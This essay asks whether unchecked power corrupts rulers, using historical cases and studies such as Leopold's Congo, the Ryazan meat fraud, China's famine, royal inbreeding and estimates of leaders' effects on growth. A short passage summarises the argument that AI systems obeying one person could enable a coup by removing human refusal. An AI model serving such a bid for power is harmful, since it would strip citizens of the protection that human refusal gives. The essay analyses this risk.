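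Leopold's rule also challenges the idea that rulers protect people whose work they need. Gathering rubber took a great deal of labour, which dead or maimed workers could not provide. According to Olson, a stationary bandit has an incentive to forbid anyone to murder or maim his subjects. One reason Leopold's regime did the opposite may be that his men on the spot had no long-term stake in the country, which gave them the incentives of roving bandits even though they worked for a stationary one. One soldier told a Danish missionary that his commissioner had promised the soldiers shorter service if they brought in plenty of severed hands.

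The Congolese also had little power to refuse. Olson's bandit limits his demands because people stop producing if he takes too much of their output, but Leopold's agents could make people work by threatening to kill them. Being useful to a ruler therefore protects people much less if he can force them to work than if they can strike, leave or do a bad job.

Leopold had unchecked power over the Congolese, but not over outsiders who might take their side, and outside pressure eventually ended his rule. The campaigner Edmund Morel noticed that great wealth was arriving in Belgium from the Congo while almost nothing but weapons went back. World opinion and the Belgian parliament forced Leopold to give up the colony in 1908.

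### What changes when AI replaces people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the dependence on other people that has limited even dictators. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse orders or delay them until they fail. AI systems loyal to one person would neither refuse nor delay that person's orders. Strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could even replace the allies who helped him seize power, so his winning coalition might shrink to almost nobody.

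The order in which AI replaces workers and soldiers could matter a great deal. If it replaces workers first, the ruler resembles an oil-rich autocrat, who has money without needing most people's labour but still has to pay soldiers and worry about revolts. His subjects might live comfortably but have little say in how he governs. If AI replaces soldiers and police first, his position is closer to Leopold's in the Congo. He still needs people to work, but he can force them to do it, and there are no human soldiers who might take their side.

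If AI replaces both workers and soldiers, a ruler gains little from people's work and has little reason to fear a revolt, so neither gives him much reason for restraint. In the earlier example, suppose AI soldiers cut the extra risk of a successful revolt from 5 percentage points to 0.01. A selfish ruler would then pay at most 0.1 to keep his subjects content, down from 50. Vast wealth would let him easily afford to be generous, but he would have to want to be.

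Rulers' dependence on the people they rule never did much to protect the people Leopold enslaved, or most of Mobutu's subjects. Citizens of democracies would lose more if it ended, because their leaders have needed millions of votes as well as the cooperation of taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers. Elections could continue for a while after leaders stopped needing that cooperation, but a leader who lost an election and refused to leave would no longer need the support of human soldiers or officials.

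Depending on supporters has also made some rulers worse. A dictator with a small coalition often has to let his generals and cronies steal, because they might replace him if he stopped them. If AI could protect him instead, he could stop the theft and spend the money on everyone else. But selectorate theory gives no reason to expect that he would, because it explains what leaders do to keep their supporters, and he would no longer need any and could do as he wished.

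All of this assumes that AI does whatever its controller intends. Developers could train AI soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that human refusal now provides. Forethought is one of several groups that want rules requiring developers to do this, and it expects public scrutiny to push governments in that direction, especially for military systems. But heads of state and company executives have an obvious interest in systems that put their orders first, and competition with a rival power could rush the decision. Human soldiers each decide whether to fire on a crowd, so a ruler can never be certain how many will obey. If an army of AI systems all runs on the same model, whoever trains that model decides for all of them in advance.

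## Flattery, missing criticism and long years in office

Most of what rulers know comes from subordinates, who often have good reasons to lie. A misled ruler can therefore do enormous harm without being any crueller or greedier than when he took power. A ruler whose AI systems had replaced his workers and soldiers would still need to learn what was happening in his country, either from people or from AI advisers that might also flatter him.

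The harm builds up in a loop. Officials fear losing their jobs if they report bad news, so they report success. The ruler concludes that his policy is working and demands more of it. Results get worse, so the officials have more to hide. By then, anyone who tells the truth contradicts both the ruler and everyone who vouched for the earlier reports, so they get rid of him, and others learn to keep quiet.

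Even mild reluctance to report bad news compounds at each level of a hierarchy. Suppose news of a failed harvest has to pass through four levels of officials, each with a 70% chance of passing it on. The news reaches the ruler 24% of the time. If he sacks someone for bringing bad news and the chance at each level falls to 50%, it reaches him only 6% of the time.

### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers have the same trouble finding out whether people support them. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on dictatorship. A dictator can force or pay people to praise him, but he still won't know whether they mean it. The more they fear him, the less he can learn from what they say, and Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

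The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu is a famous example. In December 1989, four days before his execution, he condemned unrest in another city from a balcony in Bucharest. Party officials had assembled the crowd for him, but it jeered, and video of the speech shows his shock.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned Wintrobe's argument into a model and found that his conclusion does not always follow. In the model, people always cheer a popular ruler, but fear makes some of them cheer an unpopular one too. Let p be the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone has cheered, and q the chance that he gets cheers even if he is unpopular. Once he has heard cheering,

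chance that he is popular = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

The ruler's opponents hear the same cheers he does and decide whether to challenge him. He can stop any challenge by mobilising his security forces in advance. Mobilising takes a lot of resources, but fewer in a more repressive state, where those forces are already in place. If he does not mobilise and his opponents challenge him, he survives only if he really is popular.

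The table uses invented numbers. In it, p is 40%, and opponents act if they think there is more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular.

| Level of repression | Unpopular ruler gets cheers anyway (q) | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising, as a share of the value of power | What happens after cheering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 90% | Opponents believe the cheers, and he is safe |
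| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | He gambles on the cheers and loses power 43% of the time |
| Harsh | 90% | 43% | 10% | He mobilises and is safe, though 43% of the time he had no need to |

A moderately repressive ruler is in the most danger. The harshest ruler learns almost nothing from the cheering, but he does not need to, because he can mobilise every time. This may be the worst case for his subjects, since his ignorance does not threaten his hold on power. Gehlbach and colleagues also show that partly competitive elections can help a ruler by revealing some discontent in a controlled way.

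The model is about whether a ruler survives, not how well he governs. But fear can stop people from telling him about a food shortage as easily as it can stop them from telling him that he lacks support.

### The Ryazan meat campaign

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted his country to catch up with the United States in meat production. He chose Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, to lead the way. The historian Yoram Gorlizki tells the story in *Scandal in Riazan* (2013). Ryazan had delivered 48,400 tons in 1958, and in December its party conference pledged 75,000 for 1959. Within days one of Khrushchev's trusted officials arrived and asked for 150,000, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. The regional party chief, Aleksei Larionov, agreed. Khrushchev visited in February and praised the pledge.

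By October the region plainly did not have enough cattle. Larionov called in the district party secretaries and asked them one by one, starting with his closest allies, whether they would meet the target. They all said yes, and one of them later recalled that nobody asked how they would do it.

In December 1959 Ryazan announced that it had produced 150,000 tons, and national newspapers celebrated the news on their front pages. Investigators later worked out where the figure had come from.

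| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Ryazan's real production | 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, including in Moscow shops | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted while farms were still fattening them, some counted twice and some invented | 31,200 |
| Meat that shops sold back to farms, which then submitted it again | 16,800 |
| Total | 147,500 |

The campaign left the region's collective farms almost 350 million rubles in debt and led to the slaughter of hundreds of thousands of cattle. Larionov had meanwhile promised 200,000 tons for 1960.

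Several people tried to report the deception. When an accounting official mentioned it, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window. He had a statistics inspector fired for finding irregularities in one district, and he refused to let the regional KGB head investigate letters of complaint from that district. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev about the false paperwork and asked, "Where is the meat?" The district's party secretary organised a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate, and more than 60 local dignitaries signed a denial. Moscow also received a warning about another district, but about 60 people there signed a letter dismissing it as slander, and a senior official later asked how he could have disbelieved so many comrades.

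Gorlizki argues that fear alone does not explain the fraud. He compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar region where officials cheated much less, even though their party chief also bullied them and wanted to lead the country in meat production. Gorlizki attributes the difference to personal loyalty. In Ryazan, Larionov had known his main district secretaries for years and had promoted and protected them, and the riskiest fraud was most common in their districts. Officials in Kirov had weaker ties to each other, so fewer of them would risk lying for one another. Two regions cannot prove the point, but the comparison suggests that a ruler who surrounds himself with loyal friends may hear less of the truth than one whose officials distrust each other.

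In this case the lying eventually came out. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, just before his dismissal. Khrushchev ordered investigations in other regions and removed many of their party chiefs, although he kept up the pretence that Ryazan had produced about 100,000 tons. When his colleagues deposed him in 1964, they held the affair against him. He had helped cause the fraud by demanding the impossible and rewarding people who claimed to have done it, but his colleagues still had the power to remove him.

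### False harvest reports and China's famine

China had a far deadlier version of the same problem. Its famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid collectivisation and industrial growth, officials greatly exaggerated harvests. The state took much of the grain to feed the cities and pay for imports. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign. Mao dismissed him and began purging people with similar views, just before the harvest that preceded the worst of the deaths.

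Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, offer an explanation for a large share of the deaths other than the simplest one, which is that local officials lied about the harvest and Beijing took too much grain as a result. They calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, more than the 1,871 needed for heavy work and healthy growth. People starved because some places had far too little. Yet death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person.

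Officials had inflated the harvest figures, which might have created this pattern. But the pattern remained when Meng and colleagues instead estimated production from weather, land and population. They blame the state's quota system, which fixed each region's quota in advance based on past harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when a harvest failed.

An example with invented numbers shows why productive places suffered most. Two counties have the same population. People eat normally if their county keeps 80 units of grain and start to die if it keeps less than 55.

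| | Productive county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 100 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 120 | 20 |
| Actual harvest, 15% below expectations | 170 | 85 |
| Grain left after the quota | 50 | 65 |

On average the counties keep 57.5 units, which is enough for everyone to survive, but people in the productive county die.

Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. Such quotas could have killed many people even if every official had been honest, because their reports would still have arrived too late. The central government also had a motive to exaggerate how much local officials' lies contributed. It told the public that bad weather and corrupt officials had caused the disaster, and let peasants punish local leaders for it.

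But political fear helped to make the system inflexible. Meng and colleagues say that political tensions and the weakness of the state made it hard for the government to communicate and respond. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government did not respond systematically until that summer. It sent large amounts of grain to the countryside only in 1961, running down reserves of 30 million tons. The famine therefore supports the idea that a lack of information contributes to deaths, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many deaths honest reporting by officials would have prevented.

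### Whether power makes people ignore advice

Rulers may also ignore honest advice when they get it. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested this with estimation tasks. Participants guessed a number, such as a university's tuition fees, then saw someone else's guess and could revise their own. The measure was

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

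Someone who guesses $30,000, sees advice of $40,000 and revises the guess to $32,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. When neither person is known to guess better, a weight of 0.5 usually works well because their errors partly cancel out.

In an online experiment with 254 adults, people who had written about having power gave advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for a neutral group. In a second experiment with 126 students, the averages were 0.19 for the powerful group and 0.25 for the powerless group. People who felt powerful were more confident in their first guesses, though these were no more accurate. Their final guesses about tuition were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the powerless group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. All the groups gave advice too little weight, and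 power made this somewhat worse.

See and colleagues also surveyed 208 working professionals and asked co-workers how open these professionals were to advice. Those with more power tended to be rated less open. The link was weak, but the data came from real jobs, and different people rated power and openness.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, found much larger effects. In their first experiment, students who had written about having power ignored advice completely on 65.6% of their judgments, compared with 34.2% for a neutral group. In the second, the powerful group gave advice an average weight of 0.14 and the powerless group 0.63, a gap at least five times as large as in See's experiments. The adviser's expertise made no difference to the powerful group, who ignored advice from someone who had practised the task 75.5% of the time, compared with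 9.4% for the powerless group. Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people see an expert as a competitor.

These results need particular caution because Harvard concluded that one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other work. It revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies wrongdoing. On the website Many Co-Authors, people who had published with her reported whether she had been involved in collecting the data for each study in their joint papers. The site's list counts her as involved for all four experiments in the 2012 paper and all three studies in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, a paper by the same team which reported that leaders who feel powerful talk more and their groups communicate less. Her involvement does not show that anyone falsified these data, but the findings need independent replication.

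See's findings do not depend on Gino's data. However, both experiments by See's team used power priming, which has a poor record, and the result needs a large preregistered replication by an independent team. For now, it is reasonable to think that power makes people somewhat less willing to take advice, but not that it makes them ignore experts.

### What long tenure does

If this loop continues, rulers should govern worse the longer they stay in office. The economic historians Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden tested this in *The Dictator Effect* (2015). They found that more years in office went with slower economic growth, higher inflation and worse institutions, especially in young states and in Africa and the Near East.

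The finding fits the loop, but it also fits several other explanations.

| What might happen over time | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The leader's character changes | The same person behaves worse even when the checks and information are the same as before |
| The leader ages | Decline follows age, so someone who takes office at 70 declines sooner than someone who takes office at 40 |
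| The leader becomes entrenched | Conduct worsens as rivals disappear and favoured allies gain influence |
| The leader's ideas become outdated | Performance falls faster where conditions change quickly |
| Only certain leaders survive | Averages worsen although no individual does |

Weak institutions could also explain the link between long rule and slow growth, because they make it easier for a dictator to stay in power and they slow growth whoever is in charge.

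In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017), Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci compared Italian towns where the mayor had barely won another term with towns where the mayor had barely lost. They also used a reform that limited mayors to two terms but let those already in office seek an extra one. With longer tenure, fewer firms bid for public contracts and the town got smaller discounts. Local firms won more often, and the same firms won repeatedly.

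Close elections make it unlikely that the towns differed much beforehand, so time in office probably caused much of the deterioration. The cause looks more like entrenchment than a change in the mayors' character. A mayor and a builder who have worked together for years can collude more easily than strangers, even if the mayor is no greedier than before. Some of the effect may also come from weaker accountability, as with Brazil's second-term mayors.

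Research on chief executives suggests that long-serving leaders can do worse because their ideas become outdated. Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi proposed in 1991 that chief executives experiment early on, then settle on one way of running the company and rely on fewer, more filtered sources of information. Andrew Henderson, Danny Miller and Hambrick tested a related idea in *How Quickly Do CEOs Become Obsolete?* (2006). In the stable branded foods industry, company performance improved with the chief executive's tenure and fell only among the few who stayed more than 10 to 15 years. In the computer industry, performance was best at the start and declined steadily. If power itself were causing the decline, it should have done so in both industries. AI changes even faster than computers did, so a leading AI actor's judgement might become outdated quickly without any moral decline.

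Boards could dismiss these chief executives, but dictators can often remove the people who might dismiss them. To measure how far they have done so, *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, scores each dictatorship every year on eight signs of personalist rule, in which one person, not a party or army, controls appointments and policy. The signs include whether the leader personally controls the security services, promotes officers for loyalty, and has turned the ruling party's leadership into a rubber stamp. Dictators often gain this control early, particularly if the group that brought them to power is divided into factions they can play against each other.

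Personalist rule has also become more common. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright reported in 2017 that it accounted for 23% of dictatorships in 1988 and about 40% when they wrote. Many party-led dictatorships collapsed around 1990, which raised the personalist share, so the increase does not show that the typical dictator grew more personalist in office. Leaders' average personalism score can also rise with years in office if those who fail to take control lose power sooner. But the yearly scores for a particular dictator can show him taking over the party and the police, after which usually nobody can safely tell him that he is wrong.

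### Hubris syndrome

David Owen and Jonathan Davidson argue that power can also change a leader's mind directly. Owen trained as a doctor and was Britain's foreign secretary in the 1970s, and Davidson is a psychiatrist. In *Hubris Syndrome* (2009), they described a condition that develops in office, particularly when a leader has had great success and has held power for several years with few constraints. They expected it to fade once the leader lost power, which would make it a reversible change effect.

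They listed 14 symptoms, including excessive confidence in one's own judgement, contempt for advice and loss of contact with reality. Most overlap with existing personality disorders, above all narcissistic personality disorder. Five are specific to the syndrome:

- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation
- using the royal "we"
- believing that history or God will vindicate one's decisions
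- restless, reckless and impulsive behaviour
- letting a broad moral vision override practicality and cost

A leader qualifies if they have at least three symptoms, including one from the list of five, and no other mental illness or brain disease explains them. Owen and Davidson identified five cases among the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

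The main objection to the hubris syndrome diagnoses is that Owen and Davidson based them on biographies and other public accounts, without examining the leaders. Biographers know how a leader's policies turned out, and can describe the same stubbornness as courage if a policy worked or hubris if it failed. Chamberlain's reputation, for example, depends heavily on what Hitler did after the Munich agreement. Owen also knew several of the politicians and had opposed some of them. Nobody rated the leaders without knowing who they were, and three symptoms out of 14 is a low threshold for people who chose a career that rewards confidence. The diagnoses also can't show that power caused the symptoms, because there are no measurements from before the leaders took office.

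In 2014, Peter Garrard, Owen and colleagues tried a more objective method, analysing how Thatcher, Blair and John Major spoke over their years in office. They found some of the expected changes in Thatcher and Blair but not in Major, whom they had chosen as a comparison. Three people are too few to separate the effects of a syndrome from those of changes in events, speechwriters or political style.

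The five cases may still reflect a real pattern, in which success makes a leader more confident and advisers less willing to object. But these leaders also faced more constraints than any dictator. Lloyd George, Chamberlain and Thatcher all lost office when enough of the members of Parliament they depended on withdrew their support, so their colleagues could remove them without having to diagnose the problem.

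## Absolute monarchs and benevolent dictators

In most European monarchies before 1800, the crown usually passed to the eldest son, whatever his character. The selection effect is therefore much weaker than among politicians, though some founders of dynasties fought for their thrones and some heirs lost theirs.

Researchers can't settle whether power corrupts by studying monarchs. An heir grew up expecting to rule, among servants and flatterers, so nobody could observe his character before power had begun to affect it. His younger brothers also grew up among servants and flatterers, so they are a poor comparison group. Researchers can, however, compare how well different kings ruled and examine whether it mattered that someone could stop them.

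### Able kings, inbred kings and parliaments

In the early twentieth century Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer at MIT, used historians' accounts to grade the intellect of hundreds of European royals. He also graded how each ruler's state had fared. For 339 reigns in 13 states, he rated 123 rulers as clearly capable, 128 as clearly incapable and 88 as neither. States did better under the capable rulers, but that proves little, because historians may call a king clever when his country prospers.

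Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, got around this problem by using inbreeding in royal families. Royals often married their relatives, and children of related parents are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both sides, which on average lowers their intelligence. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance, in percent, that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of siblings. Royal families did not know about the harm. Woods believed that marriages within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so any bias in his grades probably favoured inbred kings.

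Carlos II of Spain had the highest inbreeding coefficient, 25.36. His parents were uncle and niece, and their ancestors had intermarried for generations. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight. Spain declined under him, and he died in 1700 without an heir. Carlos III, who inherited the Spanish throne in 1759, had a coefficient of only 3.9, and Spain's finances and trade improved during his reign.

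Across the whole sample, a ruler one standard deviation more inbred than average left his state with about 5% less territory and 4% fewer people living in cities. These results use only family trees, borders and city populations, so they do not depend on Woods's opinions. If inbreeding harmed states only by making rulers less able, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability expanded territory by 16% and the urban population by 14%.

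Kings might have married their cousins because their states were already in trouble, and that trouble could also have caused the later decline. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore separated the inbreeding that came from the parents' own relationship from the inbreeding hidden further back in the family tree. They found similar results using the hidden part alone.

They then compared rulers who faced substantial limits on their power, such as a strong parliament, with those who did not. Among unconstrained rulers, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability added about 14% to the state's territory and 16% to its urban population. Ability made no detectable difference among constrained rulers. In England, it mattered about as much as in France and Spain until 1600, then stopped mattering as Parliament grew stronger. The estimates for constrained rulers are imprecise, but comparing rulers directly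 by inbreeding produced the same pattern.

Unchecked power made a country's fortunes depend more on who ruled it. A parliament could protect a country from an incompetent king, though it may also have held back a gifted one. A decisive advantage in AI would likewise make outcomes depend more on who held it, even if power corrupted no one.

Like the Swedish tests of politicians, these grades measure competence, and Woods tried to leave moral traits out of them. A state can also succeed without treating people well. Capable rulers tended to improve law and order and living conditions, and they fought fewer foreign wars. But they won more of their battles, and their urban populations grew mainly because they acquired cities, not because the cities they already had grew faster. A reign that Woods judged successful may therefore have been bad for the people it conquered.

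### Leaders who died unexpectedly

Modern leaders don't usually inherit their posts, and they often lose them because the economy is doing badly. Comparing growth before and after a change of leader can therefore confuse cause and effect. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

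They compared average growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Some change will occur by chance. If a country's growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the change between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5 even if leaders make no difference. Jones and Olken divided the square of each observed change by this variance and averaged the results to get a number, J. It should be close to 1 if leaders don't matter. If it is higher, and if each leader's quality is unrelated to the previous one's, then

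effect of a leader one standard deviation better = σ × √((J − 1)/5)

J was 1.31 and σ was about 6 percentage points, so a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 points to annual growth. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would have been under an average leader. For autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties or without a legislature.

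Growth changed sharply after some of the deaths. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after he died. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and has averaged 2.4% since he died in 1986. But across all 57 deaths the average change was almost exactly zero, because growth fell after some deaths and rose after others. The deaths show that individual dictators affect growth, but not that they usually raise or lower it.

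Jones and Olken also tested a version of Acton's claim, that absolute power makes rulers steadily worse. If so, growth should improve more after the death of a long-serving ruler, but it did not, even among autocrats. This result fits poorly with the finding that growth slows the longer dictators stay in office. However, 57 deaths are too few to rule out a modest effect, and growth is a crude measure of a ruler's character.

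### The case for a benevolent dictator

If individual autocrats matter so much, a good one might do more good than any elected leader could. The economist Gary Becker argued on his blog that visionary leaders can accomplish more under autocracy because they need not heed legislatures, courts or the media (quoted in Easterly 2011, *Benevolent Autocrats*). He accepted that bad autocrats can also do more damage.

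Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore is the usual example of a benevolent dictator. He became prime minister in 1959 and stayed until 1990. From 1961 income per person grew by about 6.3% a year, so it rose more than sixfold in thirty years. In South Korea, Park Chung Hee seized power in a coup in 1961, and income per person had more than tripled by the time his intelligence chief shot him in 1979. Both men jailed opponents, but few people doubt that they wanted their countries to become rich.

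Neither Lee Kuan Yew nor Park Chung Hee had unchecked power. Lee tilted elections in his favour by detaining and suing his critics, but he had to keep holding elections, and Singapore depended on foreign investors who could take their money elsewhere. Park relied on American troops and aid, and a hostile North Korea gave him a reason to build a strong economy quickly. Their records might therefore show how determined leaders act under pressure rather than how they act when nobody can stop them.

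An earlier example was Joseph II, who ruled the Habsburg lands alone from 1780 to 1790. He ended the personal bondage of serfs and allowed Protestants and Orthodox Christians to worship. He also closed hundreds of monasteries, made German the language of government and overrode local institutions, usually without asking the people affected. By 1789 what is now Belgium was in revolt and Hungary was close to it. Weeks before he died, Joseph withdrew most of his Hungarian reforms.

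Joseph doesn't seem to have become greedier or crueller in office. He was sure he knew what his subjects needed. Some who resisted him were nobles protecting their hold over peasants, and others were defending institutions they valued. With obedient AI in place of nobles and officials, Joseph could have freed the serfs completely, but he could also have imposed all his mistakes.

### Giving dictators credit for growth

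Most of the famous economic booms of the past century happened under autocrats. Easterly explains why this may not be strong evidence for benevolent dictatorship. Earlier research had found no reliable difference in average growth between autocracies and democracies, but growth varied much more among autocracies. That variation alone would be enough for most of the booms, and most of the disasters, to happen under autocrats.

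Suppose growth averages 2% a year under both kinds of leader, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in democracies and 5 in autocracies. If growth follows a bell curve, 16% of autocrats but only 0.6% of democratic leaders will preside over a boom, meaning growth above 7%. With equal numbers of each, autocrats will account for 96% of the booms. Yet 84% of autocrats will not preside over a boom, including the 16% whose economies will shrink by more than 3% a year. We therefore can't judge how likely a dictator is to produce fast growth by looking only at booms.

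Easterly then asked whether the dictators caused the variation. If they did, growth should differ a lot between rulers and stay fairly steady during each one's rule. It varied far more within rulers' tenures than between them, and high growth tended to fade while the same person was still in charge. Autocracies are also more likely to be poor, at war or dependent on exporting a few commodities, all of which make growth erratic. Easterly concluded that the figures best fit the idea that democracies cope better with outside shocks, though these other differences could also explain the pattern.

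To find out which individual leaders deserve credit, Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, borrowed a method that education researchers use to judge teachers from their pupils' test scores. They first subtracted the average growth of the leader's region in each year. The estimate is then

growth credited to the leader = ψ × (g − γ × h)

g is the growth under the leader that remains after the two subtractions, and h is the same figure for the country's other leaders. The weights ψ and γ lie between 0 and 1. A short time in office or erratic growth lowers ψ, because a good average is then more likely to be luck. For Lee, the subtractions reduce 6.3% growth to about 3 points. His ψ is 0.71, so he gets credit for about 2.1 points a year.

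The table shows some of their results. The ranges follow from the margins of error that they report.

| Leader | Country | Average growth in office | Growth credited to the leader (points a year) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seretse Khama | Botswana | 9.6% | +3.3 | 1.3 to 5.2 |
| Chun Doo-hwan | South Korea | 8.1% | +2.4 | 0.7 to 4.0 |
| Lee Kuan Yew | Singapore | 6.3% | +2.1 | 0.7 to 3.5 |
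| Park Chung Hee | South Korea | 6.4% | +1.8 | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| Dwight Eisenhower | United States | 1.2% | −1.3 | −2.4 to −0.3 |
| Mobutu Sese Seko | Congo | −3.2% | −2.0 | −3.6 to −0.3 |

Lee and Park therefore pass the test. But for 93% of the 646 leaders they assessed, Easterly and Pennings could not distinguish the leader's contribution to growth from zero. Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy to markets, is among them, because China's growth was very erratic and was also high under most of its other leaders. Leaders of established democracies made up 27% of the sample but 42% of those with clearly positive effects. Khama, at the top of the list, won regular multiparty elections, so he is a poor example of a benevolent dictator.

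The ranking also shows that growth is a poor measure of benevolence. Chun ranks above Park, but in 1980 Chun's troops killed well over a hundred people while crushing an uprising in the city of Gwangju. Eisenhower's low score partly reflects Europe's fast growth in the 1950s, because Easterly and Pennings count Europe and the United States as one region.

Average growth in office is a particularly bad guide to a leader's effect on growth. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew each leader's true effect, judging leaders by average growth gave a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming that no leader had any effect gave a typical error of 1.5 points, and the best method reduced this only to 1.3.

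### Whether good dictators are rarer than chance

*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) covers 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. An autocrat counts as growth-positive if growth under him was significantly above the average for all countries and years, and growth-negative if it was significantly below. If autocrats had no effect on growth, chance should put about 2.5% of them, or roughly 17, in each group.

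| | Expected by chance | All autocrats | In power more than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-positive | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Growth-negative | 2.5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Growth-positive autocrats were about as common as expected by chance, while growth-negative ones were almost three times as common as expected. The pattern did not change when each ruler's first two years were excluded, in case reforms took time to work, or when the last two were excluded, since a ruler who expects to fall might steal more.

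This comparison can mislead, because if a country grows slowly due to its geography or its neighbours' wars, every autocrat who governs it may look bad. Rizio and Skali therefore also compared growth before and after each ruler took power. Growth under the apparently successful autocrats was not significantly different from growth before they arrived, so many of them may have inherited a boom. Growth did fall after the unsuccessful ones took power, which makes it harder to blame the country alone, though a crisis that brings a dictator to power could also cause the fall.

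In any case, strong growth would not prove that an autocrat had good intentions. Rizio and Skali discuss a model in which autocrats deliver growth because a powerful group of supporters will remove them if they don't. In another model, the autocrat profits from growth himself, much like Olson's stationary bandit. The autocrat need not be benevolent in either model, and in the first, growth depends on a check that a holder of unchecked power would not face. The 3.3% figure therefore probably overstates the share of autocrats who were benevolent.

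### Replies in defence of strong leaders

Defenders of strong leaders can fairly object that a leader may have had an effect even if studies fail to detect it. Easterly and Pennings find it hard to measure any leader's contribution, and they accept that their method gives too little credit to leaders such as Deng and Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently. If Deng's reforms kept raising growth under his successors, their high growth makes his own record look ordinary.

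A second reply is that a leader can be strong without being a dictator. In *Do Autocratic Political Leaders Always Hamper Economic Growth?*, Emery, Spruk and colleagues (2020) examined Sir Charles Court, a forceful premier of Western Australia in the 1970s, and suggested that some autocratic tendencies in an elected leader may help growth. But Court governed within a federal system with courts and elections, so his record supports giving a leader room to act while keeping the means to stop him.

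Economists with decades of data struggle to identify good leaders even in hindsight, and an electorate or a company's board that has to choose beforehand knows much less. This weakens another possible defence of benevolent dictatorship, that people could choose someone like Lee over someone like Mobutu rather than pick a dictator at random.

### Leaders who gave up power and leaders who kept it

Economic growth is weak evidence of whether a ruler will give up power, and his willingness to do so matters more if nobody can take it from him. People who think character can withstand power often cite leaders who left voluntarily, while those who think power corrupts cite reformers who stayed.

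| Leader | What he did | Who could still limit him |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Resigned as head of the American army in 1783, and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms | Congress, the states and, as president, the voters |
| Diocletian | Gave up the Roman throne in 305, after about twenty years and a serious illness | His fellow emperors and the armies |
| Nelson Mandela | Left South Africa's presidency in 1999 after one term | Courts, parliament, his party and a two-term limit |
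| Robert Mugabe | Led Zimbabwe from 1980 to 2017 | At first a constitution that protected the white minority, and later mainly the army, which removed him |
| Yoweri Museveni | Took power in Uganda in 1986 and was still president in 2025 | The army, foreign donors and a parliament that abolished first his term limit and then his age limit |

Washington and Mandela deserve credit for giving up power, since other leaders in strong positions have broken the rules to stay. But neither could have kept power simply by deciding to. Congress could barely pay Washington's army, and the thirteen states had just fought a war against distant rule. In 1995 South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down some of Mandela's decrees and he accepted the ruling, and he was 80 when he left office.

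Washington also held power over the people he enslaved, whom the law barely protected from him, and he kept that power until he died. When a young woman named Ona Judge escaped from his household in 1796, he spent years trying to get her back. His will freed the more than 120 people he owned, but only after his wife's death. Like Leopold II, he behaved very differently toward people who could resist him than toward those who could not. His surrender of public office is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done with unchecked power over everyone.

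Diocletian comes closest to an absolute ruler who gave up power voluntarily, though illness may have influenced him, and one hostile writer of the time claimed that a junior emperor forced him out. Two years before abdicating, he had begun the empire's harshest persecution of Christians, so his willingness to leave power doesn't show that he had used it kindly. After he retired, one of his successors exiled his daughter and refused his pleas for her return. Rulers who have made enemies have good reason to fear leaving office, and this fear can keep even a tired ruler in power.

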